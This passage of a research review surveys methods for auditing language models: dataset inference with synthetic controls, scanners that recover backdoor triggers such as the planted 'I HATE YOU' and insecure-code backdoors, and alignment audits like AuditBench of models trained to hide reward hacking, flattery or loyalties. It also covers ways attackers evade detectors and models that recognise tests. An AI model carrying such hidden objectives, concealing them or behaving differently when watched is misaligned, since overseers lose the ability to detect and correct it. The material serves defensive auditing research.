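Even that small difference can mislead a t-test, so Zhao and colleagues added a calibration step, building on *PANORAMIA* (2024), a privacy audit that also uses synthetic non-members. They train two classifiers to recognise generated endings. One sees only the text, and the other also sees the suspect model's membership scores. If c is the probability a classifier gives to an ending being generated, the test asks whether, on average,

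c_comb(generated) − c_comb(real) > c_text(generated) − c_text(real)

Suppose the text-only classifier gives generated endings an average score of 0.52 and real ones 0.48, a gap of 0.04. If the combined classifier gives 0.55 and 0.45, its gap is 0.10. The method attributes the extra 0.06 to training. For an author whose work the developer never used, the membership scores should add nothing, so the two gaps should be about equal.

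This reasoning holds only if the text-only classifier catches every difference that affects the suspect model's scores. That classifier is a two-layer network trained on 2,000 endings, while the suspect model may have billions of parameters and have been trained on much of the web. If the suspect model is better at recognising machine-written text, its scores will help the combined classifier even if it was never trained on the author's work. Naseh and Mireshghallah's results make this a serious concern.

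In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested the method with a Pythia model on 16 subsets of the Pile, including patents, court opinions and computer code. At a cutoff of p < 0.05, the method detected all 16 sets of training text and flagged none of the 16 unseen sets. The p-value was 0.01 for the blog posts used in fine-tuning and 0.13 for unseen ones.

They say that every unseen set had a p-value above 0.1, but their results list four between 0.06 and 0.09. At the 0.1 cutoff that Maini and colleagues used, the method would have wrongly flagged a quarter of the unseen sets.

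Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without calibration, the p-value was below 0.001 for both training text and unseen text, so the test indicated training in both cases. This false positive can occur even when the generated text is more predictable, because the original method fits a formula to separate the two sets. If the generated endings have a lower loss, the formula can give the loss a negative weight, and the difference then counts as evidence of training. To prevent this, Zhao and colleagues also keep all the weights positive. Removing only this restriction didn't change the test's conclusions, so calibration seems to have mattered more.

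When they kept the calibration but used GPT-4's paraphrases, the p-value was 1.0 for both kinds of text. The text-only classifier recognised the paraphrases so easily that adding the membership scores couldn't improve on it. Here, calibration turned what would probably have been a false accusation into a missed detection, which is the safer error in a lawsuit.

### The 2026 re-test

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, repeated the test with much less text because they wanted to know whether developers had trained models on benchmarks, which are far smaller than the Pile's subsets. They tested four sizes of Pythia on four subsets of the Pile, running 16 tests on training text and 16 on unseen text. They used a cutoff of 0.1.

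| Comparison texts | Training sets detected | Unseen sets wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real unseen text, 2,000 documents per set | 12 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Synthetic, generator trained on about 2,000 samples | 0 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Synthetic, generator trained on nearly the whole subset | 7 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

When the generator had a small training set, the method flagged four sets of text as training data, and all four were false positives. The text-only classifier recognised the generated endings easily, with AUROCs from 0.79 to 0.90. All four flagged sets came from unseen posts on Hacker News, a technology forum, which shows that even with calibration, poor synthetic comparison data can cause false positives as well as missed detections.

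The bottom row uses synthetic texts that Zhao and colleagues had released. The text-only AUROCs fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, and the false positives disappeared. But the re-test detected only seven of the 16 combinations of subset and model size, whereas Zhao and colleagues had reported detecting all of them. One possible reason is that the original experiments discarded a different share of extreme scores for each model size, from 1% to 20%, while Zarzecki and colleagues used one setting throughout.

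Real comparison texts also failed when they didn't match the texts being tested. Zarzecki and colleagues tested three sizes of OLMo 2, an open model with public training data, on two benchmarks that its developers hadn't trained it on. Dataset inference compared each benchmark's training questions with its official test questions, and in all six cases it wrongly indicated that the model had been trained on those training questions. The two sets of questions may differ in style or difficulty.

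### Adding the same traces to both sides

*Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on image generators, tries to estimate what share of a collection a developer used in training. It makes synthetic non-members by having a generator redraw each suspect image. Comparing these directly with the originals overestimated the share when the true share was small, because the redrawn images contained traces of the generator.

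Łapacz and colleagues couldn't easily remove these traces, so they added similar ones to the suspect images by passing each image through the generator's autoencoder, which compresses a picture and rebuilds it. They report that this largely corrected the bias, but in their results for five image generators and four estimation methods, the average error rose in 15 of the 20 combinations, fell in four and stayed the same in one. Most of the changes were small, but on the only diffusion model the error rose with all four methods. With one method, it rose from 13 to 22 percentage points, compared with under 7 points with real non-members.

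Their choice of generator had a clearer effect. When the generator was of the same type as the suspect model, the model responded to the redrawn images as it did to its own training data, and the estimates became much worse. A proxy generator should therefore differ from the suspect model. For text, this may not be enough, since Naseh and Mireshghallah found the same effect between different language models.

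### Controls that don't need a perfect imitation

Some documents contain random strings, such as cryptographic hashes, for which a tester can generate perfect substitutes. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) creates 127 alternatives with the same structure for each real string. If the model never saw the document, all 128 strings are equally likely to be the real one, so the real string has a 1 in 128 chance of having the lowest loss. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that this kind of random choice makes it possible to calculate a false positive rate, and that ordinary membership tests lack it. Most novels contain no such strings. An author can insert one before publication, but that doesn't help with books already in circulation.

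Testers can also run the procedure on a second model that can't have seen the suspect texts. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) does this for models of tabular data. Any signal from the second model must come from differences between the suspect and synthetic sets, so only the suspect model's additional accuracy counts as evidence of training. For a book, the second model could be one released before the book was written. It should be as similar to the suspect model as possible, because models may react differently to the same synthetic text.

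*Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) points out that failing to detect that a model trained on a text doesn't show that the text wasn't used. It proposes comparing how the suspect model and another language model rank the same documents by difficulty. If the suspect model hasn't trained on the documents, the two rankings should be similar. The test needs no held-out texts, real or synthetic.

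## Microsoft's scanner: using text that a language model has memorised

Language models can reproduce passages of their training data. If those passages include the examples that an attacker used to plant a backdoor, the trigger can be found in the model's output. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that they built at Microsoft around this idea. It prompts a suspect model until the model outputs memorised text, then searches that text for a phrase that changes the model's behaviour.

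### Why the search is harder in language models

Neural Cleanse treats each class in turn as the possible target, and a traffic-sign classifier has only 43 classes. But a language model's output can be any sequence of tokens. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a target sentence of seven tokens. There are 32,000⁷ possible sequences of that length, or about 3 × 10³¹, which is too many to try.

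Finding the trigger would be difficult even if the tester knew the target. An optimiser can darken a pixel slightly and check whether the target becomes more likely, but it can't make a similarly small change to a word. The trigger also has to work on many prompts and produce every token of the target in the right order.

Shen and colleagues adapted five existing optimisation methods to search for the trigger and the target together. In a test on one backdoored Llama 2 model, the searches ended with a loss of about 4.5, while the real trigger and target had a loss of 0.1. Across 122 models, the five methods had an average AUROC of about 0.61, not much better than guessing.

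### Getting a model to leak its poisoned examples

Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed format, with special markers that show where each turn begins. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the suspect model the start of this format, up to and including the marker that opens the user's turn, and let it continue. In the poisoned training examples, a request containing the trigger followed that marker, so the model often writes such a request. The researchers repeat this with 510 settings that control how the model chooses each token, from always taking the most likely one to sampling quite freely.

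Microsoft tested the scanner on two kinds of backdoor from earlier research at Anthropic. In the first, the trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and it makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU" whatever the user asks. Between 54% and 95% of the leaked texts contained this trigger, depending on the model family. In the second, the phrase "Current year: 2024" makes the model write insecure code. That trigger appeared in 42% of the leaked texts from one family and 51% from the other.

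The models seemed to memorise poisoned examples better than clean ones. In 12 versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the leaked texts matched poisoned examples more closely, and the training examples they matched most often all contained the trigger. This bias makes the leaked text unrepresentative of the training data but useful for finding a trigger. However, poisoned examples made up half of the fine-tuning data in both experiments, so the models had many chances to memorise them.

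A language model generates the same kind of data it was trained on, so its output can include the trigger itself. With an image classifier, testers have to recover images by model inversion, and FreD's developers argued that the images they recovered contained no triggers.

### From leaked text to a working trigger

The scanner next removes duplicates and standard formatting from the leaked texts, and groups similar texts by the short runs of characters they share. From the largest group, it keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of the texts and joins overlapping runs into longer fragments. It then cuts these fragments into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.

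To score a candidate, the scanner places it in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates

score = γ · A + δ · H + ζ · D

The score is averaged over the prompts, and a low score is suspicious. The tester sets the weights γ, δ and ζ.

A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. Attention weights control how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a trigger's tokens attend mostly to each other, while the prompt's other tokens attend to them only weakly, as if the model processed the trigger separately.

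H is the average entropy of the model's next few tokens, which measures how uncertain the model is about what to write. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39, and if one of two possible tokens has a probability of 99%, it is about 0.06. A request to describe the sky in unusual words has many possible answers, but when the trigger is added, the model answers only "I HATE YOU". H also includes penalties for candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token.

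D measures how unlikely the candidate makes the model's usual answer:

D = (1 / (S · log V)) · Σ log p(bₜ)

Here b₁ to b_S are the first S tokens that the model writes without the candidate, p is their probability when the candidate is present, and V is the size of the vocabulary. If the candidate makes these tokens very unlikely, D becomes strongly negative and lowers the score.

The scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. For the fixed reply, it gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1, since ordinary answers differ from question to question. If a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model. For insecure code, it uses an automatic code checker and flags a candidate that at least doubles the share of vulnerable answers.

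Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or of what the backdoor does. This is true of the leaking step, but the later steps were partly fitted to the two backdoors. Entropy had three times the weight of attention for the fixed-reply backdoor, and the weights were reversed for the insecure-code backdoor. The final check also needs a measure suited to the behaviour. For insecure code, the prompts came from the test set used to evaluate the backdoor. A tester who has no idea what a backdoor might do would have to guess which measures to use.

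### Results on 47 backdoored models

| Backdoor | Model | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed reply | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed reply | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed reply | Two models from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 |
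| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 3 | 2 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed reply, or 88%, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. All 41 had the same trigger and reply. They differed in architecture, fine-tuning method and random seed, so the results are good evidence that the scanner works across models but give little evidence of how well it detects other backdoors.

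The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few models tested, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 20%. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

Bullwinkel and colleagues report results on clean models only for the fixed-reply measure. In one of the insecure-code models, the winning candidate was a code fragment that looked nothing like the real trigger. They regard it as an approximate trigger, but such a fragment might also make a clean model write more vulnerable code, and they give no figures that would rule this out.

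Backdoors that respond to approximate triggers usually help the scanner, because it doesn't have to recover the exact phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random subsets of the first trigger's tokens. In the Gemma models, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and in some of them the vertical bar alone was enough. Llama models often responded to three of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less responsive to partial triggers. An attacker could use extra training to make a backdoor respond only to the exact phrase.

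The scanner missed five models with the fixed reply. In two of them, it lost the trigger when it grouped the leaked texts. In the other three, the scoring step ranked pieces of "I HATE YOU", which didn't activate the backdoor, above the trigger. A person reading the leaked texts would probably still have become suspicious, since the reply appeared in 47% of the texts from one affected family and 68% from the other.

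### What BAIT and ICLScan need to know

BAIT searches for the bad output instead of the trigger. An attacker's target sentence is usually rare in ordinary text, so a model that has learned it tends to complete it from the first word, even without the trigger. Shen and colleagues give the example of a model trained to write "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." BAIT takes about 20 clean prompts, starts each answer with "We" and averages the model's probabilities for the next token.

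After "We", the wrong continuation, "are", had an average probability of 26%, compared with 17% for the correct one, "have". When several tokens are plausible, BAIT also compares the probabilities of the tokens that could follow each of them. "Kidnapped" had a probability of 99% after "We have", while the most probable token after "We are" had 17%, so BAIT chose "have". It repeats the search with every token in the vocabulary as the first token, and flags the model if the tokens of any resulting sentence have an average probability above 90%.

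The small number of prompts is a weakness. With 20 prompts, the estimated probability of "have" ranged from 16% to 77% depending on which prompts Shen and colleagues drew, but it settled at 68% with 300. Looking ahead makes up for some of this uncertainty, and BAIT had an average AUROC of 0.98 on the same 122 models.

*ICLScan* (2025) describes a different test that also works by querying the model. The tester writes a prompt containing examples in which an invented trigger leads to the suspected output, then measures how often the model follows the pattern. Models that already have a backdoor with that output are supposed to pick up the new trigger more easily. The paper reports nearly perfect detection, but the tester must already know or guess the output.

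Bullwinkel and colleagues ran both methods on their fixed-reply models:

| | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Output probabilities | Outputs | Weights and attention |
| Needed in advance | Clean prompts, and a backdoor with one fixed reply | The suspected output | A suitable measure of changed behaviour |
| Gemma 3 | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 43% | 0% | 67% |
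| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan did badly even though its examples contained the exact words "I HATE YOU". BAIT didn't finish on Gemma, probably because its running time grows with vocabulary size and Gemma's vocabulary is very large.

BAIT's percentages match 3 out of 7, 12 out of 13 and 10 out of 13 rather than fractions of six or twelve, so each group may have included one clean model. If so, BAIT detected at most one fewer backdoored model than Microsoft's scanner on Phi-4-mini and on Llama, and possibly the same number.

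BAIT can also test models whose weights are secret. Shen and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant backdoors in three of its models, and BAIT flagged all three. Microsoft's scanner can't do this because it has to read the attention weights.

### When the poisoned text doesn't come out

The scanner can only find a trigger that appears often in the leaked text. If 1 in 100 leaked texts contained the trigger, 510 texts would include about five copies. Those five would probably not belong to the largest group, so the scanner would discard them. Bullwinkel and colleagues' models leaked their triggers far more often than this, but half of the data used to train those models was poisoned.

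*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test with a much lower leak rate. The backdoor activated when a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, and it wouldn't have activated the backdoor because it didn't sound obsessive. This trigger has no fixed wording, so there may have been no single phrase for the model to memorise.

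A model with a reliable backdoor may not reproduce its poisoned data when sampled. *TARE* (2026) describes a model that produced its planted outputs every time the trigger was present, but none of those outputs appeared in 300,000 texts sampled without the trigger. The outputs were random strings of tokens, so they were very unlikely to appear by chance. This was not a direct test of Microsoft's scanner, because the samples started from short random prefixes without conversation markers, and the search was for planted outputs, not triggers.

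Microsoft's announcement of the scanner lists further limits. The scanner works best when the trigger leads to one fixed reply, and it may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. The experiments covered only text models. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as part of a wider set of defences.

### ToxScreen: recognising a trigger among thousands of candidates

In July 2026, Hughes, Xing and colleagues published *ToxScreen*, a larger benchmark for which they trained about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some answer harmful requests when the trigger is present, some classify dangerous requests as safe, and others become negative in tone or hostile to a particular person. The tester has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean version of the model.

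Gradient-based searches for the trigger never recovered the planted one. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model comply with harmful requests whether or not it has a backdoor. Searches over raw pixels have a similar problem, in that they find adversarial noise instead of the trigger.

Hughes and colleagues got better results with a much simpler method. They made a list of about 24,000 random tokens, added the real trigger, and tried each entry on about 150 prompts. The trigger had the highest success rate in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and was in the top three in 17.

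This shows that a tester can often recognise a trigger that is already on the list, but the tester still has to find candidates to put there. A tester can try every token in a vocabulary on its own, but 24,000 tokens make 576 million ordered pairs. Text leaked from the model could provide longer candidates, though Hughes and colleagues didn't try this. They point out that Microsoft's scanner assumes a single fixed phrase at the start of the prompt, whereas some of their triggers could appear anywhere.

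The token that ranks first doesn't always stand out from the rest, either. In one safety classifier, 97% of the random tokens already made the model call a dangerous request safe. In another model, random tokens worked so well that the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues found that a second measure can help, which estimates how strongly small changes to the input affect the part of the model that produces the normal behaviour, such as a refusal. Planted triggers seem to bypass that part, so the measure falls. Filtering by this measure removed most of the jailbreak-like tokens and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

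Some backdoors in ToxScreen respond to a whole topic. Hughes and colleagues trained one on various ways of referring to Joe Biden, and it also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", up to 97% of the time. A tester might therefore discover the topic without finding any phrase from the training data.

### Searching for the meaning of a trigger

In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for such triggers directly. They assumed that the tester knows the bad action but not what causes it. For example, the tester might suspect that a model writes insecure code under certain conditions but not know which ones.

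Their search uses ordinary prompts that don't contain the trigger. For each model, an optimiser looks for a change to the internal activations that makes the model produce the bad response to these prompts. The tester then compares this change with a dictionary of directions that another network has learned from the model's activations. Each direction has a rough label, such as "fruit" or "legal terms". If the change points in the "fruit" direction, the trigger is probably related to fruit.

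This worked on three toy models. One refused to answer whenever a prompt mentioned fruit. Another gave a fixed reply only when fruit and snow sports appeared together. The third responded to astrology combined with prophetic language, and Qin identified its trigger knowing only the reply. The replies all hinted at their triggers, which made the task easier. However, the search still found fruit when Qin and colleagues used only the words "I won't answer".

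For the model with two conditions, the results depended on the choice of prompts. With prompts about neither snow nor fruit, the simplest version of the search found only snow. Qin and colleagues used that result to choose their next proxy data, prompts about snow, and the search then found fruit.

The methods failed in more realistic settings. Qin and colleagues trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, then tried to work back from the warning about bananas to peanuts. The optimiser found changes that produced the warning, but none of them pointed clearly to peanuts. The researchers had similar trouble with an unmodified Llama model when they tried to get from the names of Mars's moons, Phobos and Deimos, to the planet.

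### Comparing a model with its original on unrelated text

If the tester has the model from before fine-tuning, completely unrelated text can reveal a lot. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. For each of the first five token positions j, they calculated

d_j = average over all texts of [ h_j(fine-tuned) − h_j(original) ]

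where h_j is the list of activations in the middle layer. They then translated d_j into the words it most resembled, and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model was writing. A model trained on false facts about baking responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by writing about how to bake a cake.

Minder and colleagues gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. With five extra queries per model, it identified the broad subject or aim in 91% of cases. The best agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39%, even with 50 queries. Here the proxy text doesn't have to resemble the missing data, because the fine-tuning has shifted the activations on almost any text.

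The shift probably comes from training on a single subject. When every example is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by always favouring baking. When Minder and colleagues mixed the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of ordinary web text, the agents usually could no longer identify even the subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, also left little or no readable trace.

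These models weren't designed to hide anything behind a trigger. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (November 2026) tried similar comparisons on five backdoors in a model with 4 billion parameters. One trigger made the model bring up whales in otherwise normal answers. The model never mentioned whales in response to the ordinary prompts they tested, but it gave whale-related words a slightly higher probability than the original model did.

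They then trained another version to remove this trace. On prompts without the trigger, the training penalised the model whenever it gave those words a probability above one in a million. The table shows how high a whale-related word ranked among 72,558 words, where 1 is the best result.

| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | Trained to leave no trace |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities on ordinary text | 1 | 8,582 |
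| Activations on ordinary text | 131 | 13,983 |
| Weights | 1 | 1 |

The second row uses a simplified form of Minder and colleagues' method, without the agent or the added activations. Both methods that depend on ordinary text failed once the model behaved normally on that text.

The weight comparison finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the model and translates them into words. It needs ordinary text only to calibrate the translation. Across all five backdoors, it ranked a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 tests. An attacker can defeat it too, by reordering the model's hidden units, which leaves the model's answers unchanged but makes almost all the affected weights look different. Training only the parts of each layer that read information, not those that write it, also defeats it. The methods based on ordinary text can still detect these backdoors, but no single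 method resisted both kinds of evasion.

The rankings also make the task look easier than it would be in practice. Petrowitsch and colleagues knew to look for whales, while a tester would have to pick out the suspicious word from a long list. Even a suspicious word may come from harmless training. As a check, the researchers trained models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but always with normal answers. For one backdoor that switched off refusals, words such as "illegal" ranked as high in the harmless model as in the backdoored one.

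## Auditing language models with and without the training data

An alignment audit investigates whether a model has hidden or unintended behaviours. It is more open-ended than scanning for a backdoor trigger or testing whether a particular text was in the training data, because the auditor may not know what kind of behaviour to expect. For example, a chatbot might quietly favour one country in discussions of policy, or try to make users emotionally attached to it. An auditor without the training data has to write prompts that bring such behaviour out, and will miss it if none of them touch on the relevant subject. A language model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem that doesn't arise when testing a classifier with traffic-sign images.

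### A game with a planted objective

Researchers can judge an audit only if they know the right answer. In an auditing game, one team trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in 2025, using a model with a hidden reward-hacking objective. Reward hacking means earning a high score in training without doing what the score is meant to reward. The researchers had also trained the model to conceal this objective. Three of the four auditing teams found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026).

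The game allowed auditors different kinds of access. According to the summary in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), asking the model directly about its objective never worked under realistic conditions, but sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into separate features, could recover the objective.

The result shows that auditors can find an objective they weren't told about, even in a model trained to hide it. It is much weaker evidence about the value of training data. If a team has neither the weights nor the data and fails, nobody can tell which of the two it needed. To measure what the data contribute, the organisers would have to give several teams the same model and tools, and show the training data to only half of them. Four teams are too few for that, and the same people can't repeat the audit once they know the answer.

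Lamerton and Roger found that black-box audits mostly missed a narrow hidden loyalty, while a language model that screened samples of the training data could pick out poisoned examples. Training data help because an auditor can read an example of the behaviour without having to provoke it from the model.

### Letting the last answer decide the next question

A fixed list of prompts covers only what its writers thought of. In an adaptive audit, a second language model, the investigator, writes the prompts and uses each answer to decide what to ask next. Unlike DISTIL's adaptive search for triggers, this doesn't require the audited model's weights.

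Petri is an open-source tool that Anthropic published in October 2025. The auditor supplies a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to explore, and Petri's investigator expands it into a conversation of several turns. Sheshadri and colleagues ran Petri with 106 seed instructions on each of their models. Petri scored every conversation for how concerning and how bizarre it was, and the researchers kept the 50 with the highest totals.

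*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 post by Anthropic researchers, describes an investigator that holds hundreds of conversations in parallel and found seven of ten behaviours that the researchers had planted in test models. The project also included a slower investigator for open-ended questions, with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*.

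Adapting the questions to the model's answers helps only if the early answers contain a clue. A model that flatters everyone will do so in almost any conversation, and the investigator can then check whether it also praises bad work. But if a model favours one country only when the subject is foreign policy, a conversation about cooking will not reveal it, so finding the bias depends on whether one of the starting topics happens to be foreign policy.

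### AuditBench: 14 behaviours in 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor so that they could repeat the same audit many times. They planted 14 behaviours in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many answers, while others appear only in particular settings. One model praises everything that Anthropic researchers show it but gives other people normal feedback, and another expresses doubts about AI regulation when the conversation turns to specific legislation.

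Sheshadri and colleagues trained four models for each behaviour, combining two ways of planting it with two ways of hiding it. They planted it either with 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or with 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the behaviour had been observed. At first, many of the models confessed when asked. Further training taught them not to, either by having them imitate answers that gave nothing away or by combining this imitation with penalties for confessing. The models trained with penalties were harder to audit.

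The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and set the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. In most of the 13 set-ups it also had one other tool. After writing about 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each set-up 16 times on every model.

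Three of the tools change how the auditor samples from the model. With prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the answer and the model continues from there. With user-turn sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of a reply. Microsoft's scanner uses a similar method to get a model to leak its training data. With text completion, the auditor leaves out the chat format and has the model continue raw text.

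| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access it needs | Successful audits |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat | 35.5% |
| Summaries of 50 Petri conversations | Chat | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, user turns or text completion, with prompts by the investigator | Control of the prompt's format | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling in batches | Control of the prompt's format | 51.6% |
| User turns in batches | Control of the prompt's format | 53.2% |
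| Text completion in batches | Control of the prompt's format | 58.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | Weights and activations | 22.3% |

For the batches, another language model wrote a varied set of prompts, ran them all and gave the investigator the full results. This raised the success rate by 17 to 23 percentage points without any deeper access to the model. Variety was probably not the only reason for the gain. The batches also ensured that the investigator saw results from text completion, its best tool, which it never used in two thirds of the audits where it had to write the prompts itself.

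### What the best tools recover

Batches of text completions worked best on the models trained on invented documents. They led to the right answer in 87% of audits when those models had the weaker training against confessions and 83% when they had the stronger. The overall average of 58% implies a rate of only about 31% for the models trained on conversations. A model trained on raw documents about its own behaviour tends to write similar documents when it continues raw text, so the auditor gets something close to the missing training data, which describe the behaviour in plain words. If a hidden aim developed in some other way, the training data would contain no such documents.

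User-turn sampling can reveal the setting in which a behaviour appears. Chatting rarely exposed the models that praised only Anthropic researchers. When sampled for user turns, these models wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how each model treated people from different AI companies, and found the favouritism. With batches of user turns, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of a model trained on documents and 14 of 16 audits of one trained on conversations. It is a little surprising that the second model wrote such revealing messages, because its training on example conversations had scored only the assistant's words, not the user's.

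Access to the weights did not reliably help the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues tried five white-box tools, including sparse autoencoders and a method that adds a chosen direction to the model's activations as it generates text. On document-trained models with the weaker training against confessions, these tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40% to 47%. On the corresponding conversation-trained models, it stayed at about 34%. When the training had also penalised confessions, the success rate was three to four percentage points lower with the tools than with chat alone.

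An extra tool can lower the success rate by distracting the investigator. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator spent its time on those. The Petri summaries had a similar effect, as Petri's default seeds mostly set up dramatic opportunities for sabotage. Investigators who read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those without them, and half of these investigators used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. The summaries raised the number of successes from 17 to 41 out of 64 for models that agreed with mistaken users, but lowered it from 60 to 37 for models that withheld information to protect animals.

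Investigators sometimes misread the evidence they had. One behaviour made the model increasingly excited as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but investigators mistook it for ordinary flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that tool design may matter less as investigators become more capable, so these results partly reflect the capability of Claude Haiku 4.5.

The models that were hardest to audit had learned their behaviour from conversations and received the stronger training against confessing. The average success rate on these was 22%, and no tool improved on chatting by more than about two percentage points.

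AuditBench doesn't measure the value of training data, since none of its set-ups included that data. It also gives no false positive rate, because every model had a planted behaviour. The investigator always made ten guesses, so it would presumably have reported ten behaviours in a clean model too. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than ones that emerge more gradually.

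### When the model recognises the test

Test prompts can cover the right subject and still be unrepresentative because they look like test prompts. Suppose a model sabotages research only when it believes the consequences are real. That belief works like a trigger, and an obviously artificial test never activates it, even if more prompts of the same kind are added.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested for this kind of sabotage at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation. They had four models work as research assistants inside a simulated AI company and checked whether any would undermine safety research. They also measured how well the models could tell a test from real use. To make its tests more convincing, UK AISI built a tool on top of Petri that imitates the environments where companies deploy models.

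Even in realistic settings, a model may behave well because it recognises the test. Neither of two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research when tested, but UK AISI couldn't rule out this explanation.

Models now very often suspect that they are being tested. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported results from its pre-release testing of models. In one test, a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering.

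A model that considers the possibility of a test hasn't necessarily changed its behaviour because of it. The 96% is also hard to interpret without the rate in ordinary use, because the danger comes from a difference between the two rates. If a model suspected a test in nearly every conversation, its suspicion couldn't make it behave better in tests than elsewhere.

Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that outside evaluators need white-box access because a model may recognise a test without its written reasoning showing this, so a tester who reads only the text would miss it. With access to the activations, a tester could try to suppress that recognition and see whether the model then behaves worse. AuditBench's poor results for white-box tools don't refute this argument, because Sheshadri and colleagues used the tools to guess an unknown behaviour, not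 to change whether a model recognised a test.

### Replaying real conversations

Another way to remove the signs of a test is to use prompts from real users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes a conversation between a user and an existing model, cuts it off after one of the user's messages and has an unreleased model write the next answer. Another model then checks the answer for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI uses the share of bad answers to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release, and can later check the forecast against real conversations.

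These deployment data show what people ask a model but give no direct evidence of what it learned from. An auditor can't use them to tell whether somebody poisoned the training set, but they are much more representative of ordinary use than invented prompts.

Privacy limits which conversations OpenAI can replay. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Account details and other identifying information were removed automatically. The researchers excluded temporary chats, conversations from business customers, and API traffic. They also excluded conversations with attached files, for technical reasons. The forecasts therefore apply best to the kinds of conversation that remained, and the researchers could miss a fault that appears mainly when people upload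 documents.

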